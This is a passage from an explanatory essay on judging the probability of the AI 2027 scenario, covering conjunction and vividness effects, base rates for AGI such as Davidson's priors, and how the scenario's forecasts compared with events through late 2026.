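Counting may not be enough for someone reading a scenario, though, because they usually see only the detailed version. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students saw "bank tellers" and "bank tellers and active feminists" on the same page, so they could notice that one group contained the other.

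Kahneman and Hertwig tested this case together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description of interest. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including anyone who was either, just as "friends and colleagues" can include colleagues who aren't friends. He proposed the clumsier "bank tellers and are feminists" to prevent this. The experiments also differed in how many unrelated descriptions, such as "high school teachers", the students judged alongside the one of interest.

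Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people, having published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. These are the average estimates out of 100, with different people answering each row:

| Description | 2001, one unrelated item | 2001, no unrelated items | 2001, five unrelated items | 2021, no unrelated items |
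|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001 Hertwig's wording removed the error only when the students had nothing else to judge. This surprised Kahneman, who suggested that people think more carefully about a description when they see it alone. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error. He also pointed out that adding unrelated items had lowered the estimates for bank tellers but had hardly changed those for the combination, so an experimenter could make the error appear or disappear by choosing which other items to include.

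The 2021 replication also had no unrelated items, but this time the error was about the same size with both wordings, so people apparently weren't misreading "and". However, Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked about James, a rebellious man from a family of artists, and the error did not appear. People estimated that 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15 in 100 were Republicans and artists. In the 2001 experiments, the question about James had produced the error in some versions but not others.

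After forty years of argument, it is reasonable to believe that the Linda effect is real and that details can make a claim seem more probable even when people are counting. But the effect depends heavily on the story and on what people compare it with. The official can infer almost nothing from the 85% in the first experiment about what share of AI 2027's readers overestimate its chances.

### Vivid writing

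Psychologists have had trouble showing that vivid writing persuades people, so if readers overestimate the probability of AI 2027, Scott Alexander's lively rewriting may not be the reason. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found that colourful language and pictures usually made little or no difference to what people believed. Stories about individual cases, however, often influenced people more than statistics did.

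These results are consistent with the idea that a story persuades more by supplying a cause or an example than by the quality of its prose. The Polish invasion scenario was only a few words long. A dry version of AI 2027 with the same chain of events might therefore inflate readers' probability estimates about as much as the published one.

Taylor and Thompson also noticed that laboratory experiments might miss the main advantage of vivid writing. Participants read whatever the experimenter gives them, but a busy official chooses among dozens of documents, and a vivid scenario may influence her more just because she finishes it. She then knows one possible future in detail and may know the others only from a summary. Even if the scenario doesn't directly mislead her, it affects which possibilities she thinks about.

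### Causes that nobody listed

People also make the opposite mistake of neglecting possibilities that nobody has mentioned. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for problems such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, and a final branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram gave this last branch a probability of about 8%.

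Other people saw a diagram with several branches missing. The first group had given those branches about 39% in total, so the second group should have raised "all other problems" to about 47%, but they raised it only to 14%. They had shifted most of the missing causes' probability to the causes still shown. Professional car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

The official could easily do this with her security programme. If her threat assessment lists hackers, bribed employees and stolen hardware, she may give "everything else" 5% without asking what it includes. A scenario in which an AI system helps the thieves from inside the company would then rightly raise her estimate of the risk of theft. Many people who read AI 2027 in 2025 had probably never considered that AI might speed up AI research. If they had been treating this as almost impossible, reading the scenario corrected a mistake,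 even if they had no good argument for their new figure.

Imagination can also help people understand numbers they already have. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports that people judged the risks of Covid better when researchers gave them facts about the risk and asked them to imagine the consequences. The facts are an important part of that result, and a reader caught up in the plot of AI 2027 can easily skip the footnotes that contain its supporting facts.

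The car experiment is also a reason not to rely on one scenario. Someone who learns from AI 2027 that theft is a serious danger may attribute too much of that danger to China, the only thief in the scenario. Even if her estimate of the overall risk of theft improves, she could come away with a worse idea of how it would happen and spend the security budget on the wrong defences.

### From one sentence to a long scenario

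These experiments are hard to apply to AI 2027. Most added a single cause or asked people to imagine one event for a few minutes, then measured their beliefs immediately. AI 2027 has dozens of linked events. Each link might add to the effect, or a long chain might give readers more chances to find something they don't believe. The effect might also fade within a week, or grow as readers forget the authors' warnings and remember the plot.

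Still, the direction of the effect is fairly predictable. Adding a cause to a scenario raised probability estimates among professional forecasters as well as students, and having people imagine an event raised them in several kinds of experiment. So readers who can follow AI 2027 easily will probably think its main events are more likely than they did before reading it.

Whether raising their estimates makes readers less accurate should depend on how much they have already thought about the subject. Someone new to the idea of automated AI research is more likely to have overlooked possibilities that should raise their estimate. A specialist has already considered most of these, so a further increase is more likely to be an overestimate. Tetlock's results support this, since his exercises reduced accuracy most among open-minded specialists. Many people who discuss AI scenarios for a living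 are open-minded specialists, and they may wrongly assume that their expertise protects them.

A randomised experiment could measure the effect directly. Researchers would need a new scenario as detailed as AI 2027, because many suitable participants have already read the original or heard how it ends. They could recruit policy staff, AI specialists and members of the public, and randomly give each person one of four texts:

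- the scenario;
- a plain report with the same arguments and evidence but no story;
- an equally detailed scenario in which AI progress stalls;
- an unrelated text of the same length.

Participants would give probabilities before reading, immediately afterwards and a month later. If the estimates have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, 400 people per text would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points between two texts. The study would need 1,600 people in all, and more to compare specialists with the public.

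Comparing the scenario with the plain report would show how much the story itself adds. If the report raised the estimate for theft from 20% to 25% and the scenario raised it to 35%, the extra ten points would come from the story. If both raised it to 30%, the arguments would explain the whole change. The stalled scenario would show whether readers can be moved just as easily in the other direction. If they can, that would be a reason to distrust both changes.

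The questions should cover both the path the story describes and the alternatives. For example, researchers could ask some participants for the chance that any foreign government steals a leading model before 2029, and ask others for separate estimates that China steals one first, that another foreign government does, and that no foreign government does. If the three separate estimates add up to 100% before reading and 130% afterwards, the scenario has made people's beliefs less coherent, and researchers can tell this without waiting for 2029.

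Researchers could test whether the scenario made people more accurate by including questions about the next six months, such as whether a public model will match a particular test score. Once the outcomes were known, they could compare Brier scores for forecasts made before and after reading. A few dozen such questions would be much better than one or two, because a fast year for AI could make a scenario of fast progress seem more accurate than it was, just as Canada's survival made the experts who had refused to imagine its end seem more accurate than they were.

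## Whether advanced AI has a base rate

If the official suspects that AI 2027 has pushed her estimates too high, she needs something to check them against. Forecasters would usually tell her to start with a base rate. One is easy to find for a new road, but for AI that can do any mental task, she first has to decide which past events were similar, and the base rate varies a lot with her choice.

### Where base rates work

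In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique. They take an inside view, basing their predictions on their own plans and scenarios and neglecting past statistics. Taking the outside view means mostly ignoring the details of the case and looking at how similar cases turned out.

Daniel Kahneman had seen the difference while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel, a story retold in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). The team members each wrote down how long the work would take, and their guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert then tried to recall how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess but hadn't used it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight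 years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. Kahneman says in McKinsey Quarterly that one reason such plans fail is that most of the things that can go wrong are too unlikely to anticipate, but something probably will go wrong.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A planner collects enough comparable past projects for statistics, finds the spread of their results, and places the new project within it. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. These forecasts hadn't become more accurate in 70 years.

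*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* uses 172 completed road projects, of which 80% went over budget by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should add 32% to her estimate, so £100 million becomes £132 million. If she accepts a 50% chance, she adds 15%. She doesn't have to predict what would cause an overrun, such as bad weather or a bankrupt contractor.

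The method works for roads because there are many of them and their planners keep making the same kind of mistake. Flyvbjerg thinks it helps most with projects that are new to an organisation but use familiar technology. The official's security programme roughly fits that description, since governments have vetted staff and built secure data centres before. Flyvbjerg also admits that the method can miss outcomes with no precedent, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Anyone forecasting superhuman AI faces both difficulties.

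### The reference class problem

Even for theft, the official has to choose which past projects to count. In the invented figures at the start, spies obtained the crucial secrets in 6 of 20 comparable projects, a base rate of 30%. Suppose that private companies ran 8 of those projects and lost their secrets in 4, while governments ran the other 12 and lost theirs in 2. A private company holds the AI models, which suggests a rate of 50%, but her programme would give the company government protection, which suggests 17%. She could count only private companies with government protection, but there might be just one such case.

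Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) explains that an event can belong to several classes, and that its probability can change with the class. The problem is usually associated with accounts that define probability as a frequency, but he argues that it also affects others, including versions of the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. Some accounts escape the problem, but he thinks they don't make clear why anyone should use probability as a guide to action.

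So the official can't avoid the problem by calling her 30% a personal opinion. If a colleague asks why it isn't 3%, she has to say what the theft resembles.

### Seventy years without success

The simplest base rate for artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from the history of AI research. The field began in 1956, and we can treat each of the about 70 years since then as a failed attempt to build AGI.

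The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After n attempts and s successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the fraction of successes we would have if we had also seen one extra success and one extra failure. After 70 failures, the chance of AGI next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of no AGI in the next ten years is

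71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

which leaves a 12% chance that it arrives within the decade.

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson, who later debated AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, found a serious fault in this calculation. Someone using Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly, so the rule's early estimates are much too high, and its estimate is still somewhat too high after 70 failures.

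The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting calendar years gives 1957, when the field was tiny, as much weight as 2026. We could instead count researcher-years, each being one year of work by one researcher. If research grows by 11% a year, roughly the rate at which AI papers had been increasing when Davidson wrote, the field will do about as much work in the next seven years as in its whole history. Laplace's rule then gives a 50% chance of AGI within those seven years. In Davidson's comparison, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% when he counted calendar years and 71% when he counted researcher-years.

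### Davidson's version

Davidson replaced the 50% with a more believable starting figure. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then in his main version the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of success within the next k years is

k/(N + n + k − 1).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. Davidson preferred an N of about 300. After 70 failures, that gives a 1 in 370 chance of AGI next year and a 2.6% chance in the next ten years.

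The 70 failures only reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A very low figure therefore has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with, rather than from the long record of failure that people often cite as a reason to think AGI is far away.

To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of cases. He called the results "semi-informative priors", a prior being the probability someone holds before considering more specific evidence. The third column below applies his formula to the ten years after 70 failures:

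| Reference class | Chance in the first year of research | Chance in the next ten years | Why use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% | Researchers are deliberately trying to build AGI |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | AGI might have effects on that scale |
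| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% | The records are good |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% | A higher figure would predict too many breakthroughs at once |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant and the mathematical conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. Planners often face this trade-off, because the cases with the best data may not be the ones most like their own. He also thought a reasonable person could differ from his starting figures by a factor of three or more.

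He then counted attempts in three ways. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% for growth in research and 15% for growth in the computing power behind the largest AI system. He combined these using weights chosen by intuition, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

The 15% base rate itself depended on a forecast, because Davidson had to guess how much companies would spend on computing. His low guess was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and companies reached that level more than a decade early.

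Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had heard only how much research was going on and that nobody had built AGI. This is a useful starting point, but the official also knows a good deal about what AI systems can now do.

### Other comparisons

Sceptics often compare forecasts like AI 2027 with earlier predictions that AGI was close, a class that can't contain a success until AGI arrives. All the predictions whose dates have passed were wrong, which seems to imply that new ones will be wrong too, but predictions before 1903 that people would soon fly in powered aeroplanes had an equally bad record. As a fairer test, Davidson suggests collecting technological predictions that sounded wild between about 1850 and 1920 and counting how many came true. His own list of 11 successful research efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years, has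 the opposite bias because it leaves out fields that failed, though he tried to correct for this.

People who expect AGI to transform the economy often compare it with the great changes of the past. Counting the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution as two such changes in 10,000 years gives a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year. But technology advances much faster now than it did in the Bronze Age. When Davidson assumed that the chance of such a change rises with the pace of technological progress, his upper limit was 1 in 130 a year, almost 40 times higher. He also warned that AGI might be a larger change than any in the past.

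Many AI forecasters prefer to extend trends in AI itself, because these measure the technology they want to predict. They generally expect AGI much sooner than base rates suggest. According to Sarma and colleagues, models based on trends in computing power have central estimates in the 2030s, while Davidson's calendar-year method gives only a few per cent chance of AGI in the next decade.

Extending a trend raises a version of the reference class problem, because the forecaster has to choose which years to use. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to its earlier rate. He often predicted a rate halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued and many of his forecasts were too low.

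A forecast also depends on whether it assumes linear or exponential growth. If a test score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points every year gives 12% four years later, while doubling the score every year gives 64%. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that progress on these tests was closer to exponential.

A base rate can go out of date, as one has in mathematics. Davidson's figure of about 1 in 170 a year for conjectures is based on accurate records, but they come from a period when people solved problems without AI. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open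 problems.

### Kokotajlo's complaint

Four years before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), which begins with someone telling him that any attempt to understand AGI takeoff had to use the outside view because nobody had ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would be a much better way to predict the next takeoff if we had already seen many.

His main complaint was that people used "outside view" for very different methods. Some had a reference class and data. Others extended a trend, averaged several methods, deferred to experts or corrected for a suspected bias. Some just felt that AGI sounded too much like science fiction. He lists a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra among both the things people call the outside view and the things they call the inside view.

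He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. Yet the evidence that the outside view works comes largely from reference classes, so people were using its good reputation to make their hunches seem more credible. He recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method used.

Kokotajlo still saw a use for base rates. He wrote that he loved both reference classes and trend extrapolation, and that every method on his lists had its uses. One of his examples of clearer wording states a preference for trends in the performance of GPT models over trends in computing power or world economic output, because the GPT trends are "more directly related" to when AGI will arrive. AI 2027 takes a similar approach in its early chapters.

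One reviewer objected that people misuse plenty of useful words, including "truth", and that "taboo the outside view" had itself become a slogan that tended to harm conversations. The reviewer preferred to ask people what they meant. Another reader kept using both "inside view" and "outside view" because looking for patterns really does differ from working out mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his own.

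The milder version is enough for the official. If an adviser says that AI 2027 is unlikely "on the outside view", she should ask which past cases he has in mind and how many there are. If he has none, he is giving her his intuition, which may still be right. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't make AI 2027 more probable. A poor reference class gives her less to check the scenario against, so she has reason to be less certain both that it will happen and that it won't.

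### The case against using any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for extinction risk from AI.

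Some people see no useful class of past cases for advanced AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* makes a similar point about deaths caused by AI so far. Extrapolating from that record would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the record covers current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

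A good theory can help forecasters estimate the risk of an event that has no recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. From these they can work out how much rarer larger impacts are, and they can also work out how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and government.

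That leaves judgement, and forecasters disagree. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Predicted dates are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a survey question about the same milestone can move experts' answers by 10 to 15 years.

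Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think a good track record would settle who is right. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. If her questions have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this affects only one question in a hundred, and worsens her Brier score on those questions by an average of about 0.00003. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

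The calculation depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose we asked her 1,000 independent questions, all about events with a one in a million chance. She would say 1% each time, and probably none of the events would happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). So we can catch a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of rare events in general. But we can't learn this way whether she exaggerates the risk from AI, because we don't know whether AI belongs with the other rare events.

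Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a much weaker objection to the numbers the official needs. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, as long as the questions measure something that matters. A forecast of whether a foreign government will steal a leading model before 2029 is closer to these than to a forecast of extinction. Spies have stolen valuable secrets many times, and investigators could often confirm the theft.

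They also argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they can do, for instance by limiting openly available AI models, and that "an expert guessed 10%" isn't much of one. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the essay questioned how they can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader added that policies should also work if the risk is high.

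A government that refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to act. The official's quick security measures were worth buying if the scenario they were meant for had more than a 10% chance of happening. If she turns them down because nobody can estimate that chance, she is acting as if it were below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments should demand stronger evidence before they restrict people's freedom. That is reasonable, but it only raises the threshold, perhaps to 20%.

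Another reader pointed out that, even with a threshold, a risk estimate may be low only because it assumes precautions will be taken. If we were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a disastrous impact would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. We can estimate the danger from asteroids without the programme, but it is hard to say what "without any safety work" would mean for AI, because companies have to make their products controllable to sell them. An official who hears that the risk is 3% should ask which precautions that figure assumes.

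### When the past should outweigh the story

A base rate should dominate when roughly the same process produced many completed cases and nobody has strong evidence that the new case is different. The official's estimate of when her own programme will finish probably meets these conditions. If similar programmes took 40% longer than planned (an invented figure), she should expect a 24-month schedule to take about 34 months. A detailed plan from her contractor isn't a good reason to ignore the base rate, because the late programmes had detailed plans too.

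Reviewers applied this test to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters had added 25% for risk and optimism to a basic cost estimate of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Based on earlier rail projects, an 80% chance of staying within budget required adding 57%, for a total of £400 million. The rules allowed a smaller addition if the promoters had strong evidence that they managed risk better than others, but the reviewers thought the case for one was weak. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says more generally that an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or come with clear and reliable evidence for the difference.

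A base rate should only set the starting point for estimating when AGI will arrive, because the past cases are few and only loosely resemble AGI, and the pace of research has changed. The official could start with a 2.6% to 12% chance of AGI in the next decade and expect to revise it substantially. She should revise it for evidence that isn't captured by counting the years of research without AGI, and that she would be unlikely to see if AGI were still many decades away. AI solving famous mathematical problems is such evidence, since most researchers had expected it much later. A trend deserves more weight if someone can explain what drives it and it has continued since forecasters first relied on it. How smoothly one event in AI 2027 leads to the next shouldn't affect her estimate.

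Davidson's method can't make these adjustments by itself. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. It would have fallen by the same amount whether AI had stalled in those years or improved enormously, because the only evidence the calculation uses is that AGI hadn't arrived.

She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Davidson assumed that computing power would grow quickly when he arrived at 15%. If she starts from that figure and then reads in AI 2027 that companies are building enormous data centres, she should raise her estimate only if they are building faster than he assumed.

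## How AI 2027 and its rivals have compared with events

AI 2027 has done well so far, but nearly all the evidence concerns its early chapters, which its authors considered the easier part. By December 2026, the official could compare the story with the twenty months of events since April 2025. Its authors had also changed their dates several times and graded their own predictions, and other forecasters had answered some of the same questions without writing a story.

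### The growth curve behind the date

The timelines supplement to AI 2027 forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended a trend in the "time horizons" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The other method estimated when AI would master a set of machine-learning problems, then added time for whatever else real engineering requires. The forecasters gave a range for each uncertain quantity, and a computer drew from those ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of dates.

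In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of this model. One of its main targets was a growth curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. All the doublings that will ever happen then take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it started.

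The starting point has little effect on the date, even for a finite target. On this curve, an AI that starts with 15-minute tasks needs 9.4 doublings, which take 28 months, to reach tasks that take a month of full-time work (about 167 hours). Starting with one-second tasks, which are 900 times shorter, would require 9.8 more doublings but add only 11 months, compared with 44 months if each doubling took a steady 4.5 months. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and only slightly on measurements of how good AI is.

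An infinite time horizon isn't absurd. A programmer who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a longer one, so an AI might go from handling months of work to having no practical limit. This suggests that the curve bends upwards at some point, but not when.

titotal also found that a curve the team had circulated in public was not one the model produced. The mistake affected how people could judge the forecast later. By early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated, time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027. They had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph. Someone who trusted the graph would have thought AI was a third slower than predicted, while someone who ran the model would have found it on schedule.

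AI Futures Project later replaced the April model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The first model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't found. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the supplement, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

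*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for predicting dates. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. These points are close to titotal's objections.

titotal had also argued that people shouldn't base major life decisions on such a model. Michelle Ma replied that flawed models can still guide action, because someone who carries on as before is also betting on a date. But this only shows that the official needs some estimate. It doesn't give her a reason to prefer one from a curve that reaches infinity to her own rough guess.

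### How the dates moved

The team has also forecast other milestones, which are easy to confuse. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is slightly less demanding than the superhuman coder. Next comes the superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the best human ones without AI. AGI is the hardest of these milestones. These are the authors' medians, except where the table gives a probability:

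| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |
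| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the team | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the team |

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected the automated coder, the easiest milestone in the table, to arrive later than he had once expected AGI. His dates then came forward again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the first move forward. Time horizons were doubling faster than the three had thought, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, this lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

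The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecasts, had a median of January 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2050. That month, the team also decided that future forecasts would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. It had never properly settled whether its earlier dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, so the later rows of the table aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

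By August, the team had two new ways to estimate when coding would be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift stood at 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In the full model, all three methods gave him similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

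The three methods' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because one person chose the inputs for all of them. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. New evidence surprised the whole team less than three months later.

### Grading the story

For each measurable prediction in AI 2027, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October, so the rise took roughly six months instead of two.

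Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, though the two graders doubted that any company had carried out a much larger training run since February 2025.

Their overall figure of about 65% depends on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across them, which gave 58–66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they didn't think deserved nearly half the weight. This reason is sensible, and the choice made their own forecast look worse.

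In AI 2027, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence spans the year 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

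Most of AI 2027's written descriptions of 2025 held up. Coding agents became useful while personal assistants struggled to find users, and agents were impressive but unreliable. But the scenario put its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real gap between the top American companies was about zero to two months.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's comparison of the story with events in autumn 2025, was more generous. It judged that nearly every prediction for August had come true by the end of September, putting the world about one month behind the story. Five months of progress in the story had taken six in reality, a pace of roughly 83%. The review also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Descriptions such as "agents struggle to get widespread usage" can be judged more generously than test scores.

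By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, up from 65% in February. Some of the rise may come from a change in what they counted. They had removed the predictions for mid-2025 test scores, including one for SWE-bench that was far off, and those for late-2025 computing power. Old predictions do become less informative as new data arrives, but the February and August figures don't measure quite the same thing.

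The AI 2027 team called public attention to AI their biggest predictive error, because a survey they had used to measure it showed no increase. They also thought the scenario was wrong about mid-2026, when it has China gather its AI researchers around one company, because they would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario was closer on the technical gap. It predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, and on one index of test scores they were about four months behind.

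The security grade matters most to the official. In AI 2027, the leading company is protected against criminal gangs by this stage. Lifland and his colleagues judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, although their models might be better protected than the companies in general. The scenario's claim about security was one of her essential claims, and it seems to have been too optimistic, which makes her programme more necessary.

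### METR's estimate

In November 2026, METR published the evidence that changed the team's dates most. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and interviewed about 15 employees. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself.

METR measured progress with an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other causes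 had probably mattered more at the start.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Roughly, if progress is 1.9 times its old speed, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Adding the original 1 gives about 1.7.

In AI 2027, AI research reaches this speed-up about five months later, in the spring of 2027. Yet in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the one that predicted the fastest progress, had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4%.

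If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, a 1.7-fold or twofold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in algorithmic progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more training compute and researchers find better algorithms. If each contributes half of normal progress, the contribution from algorithms has to triple, from one half to one and a half, for total progress to double.

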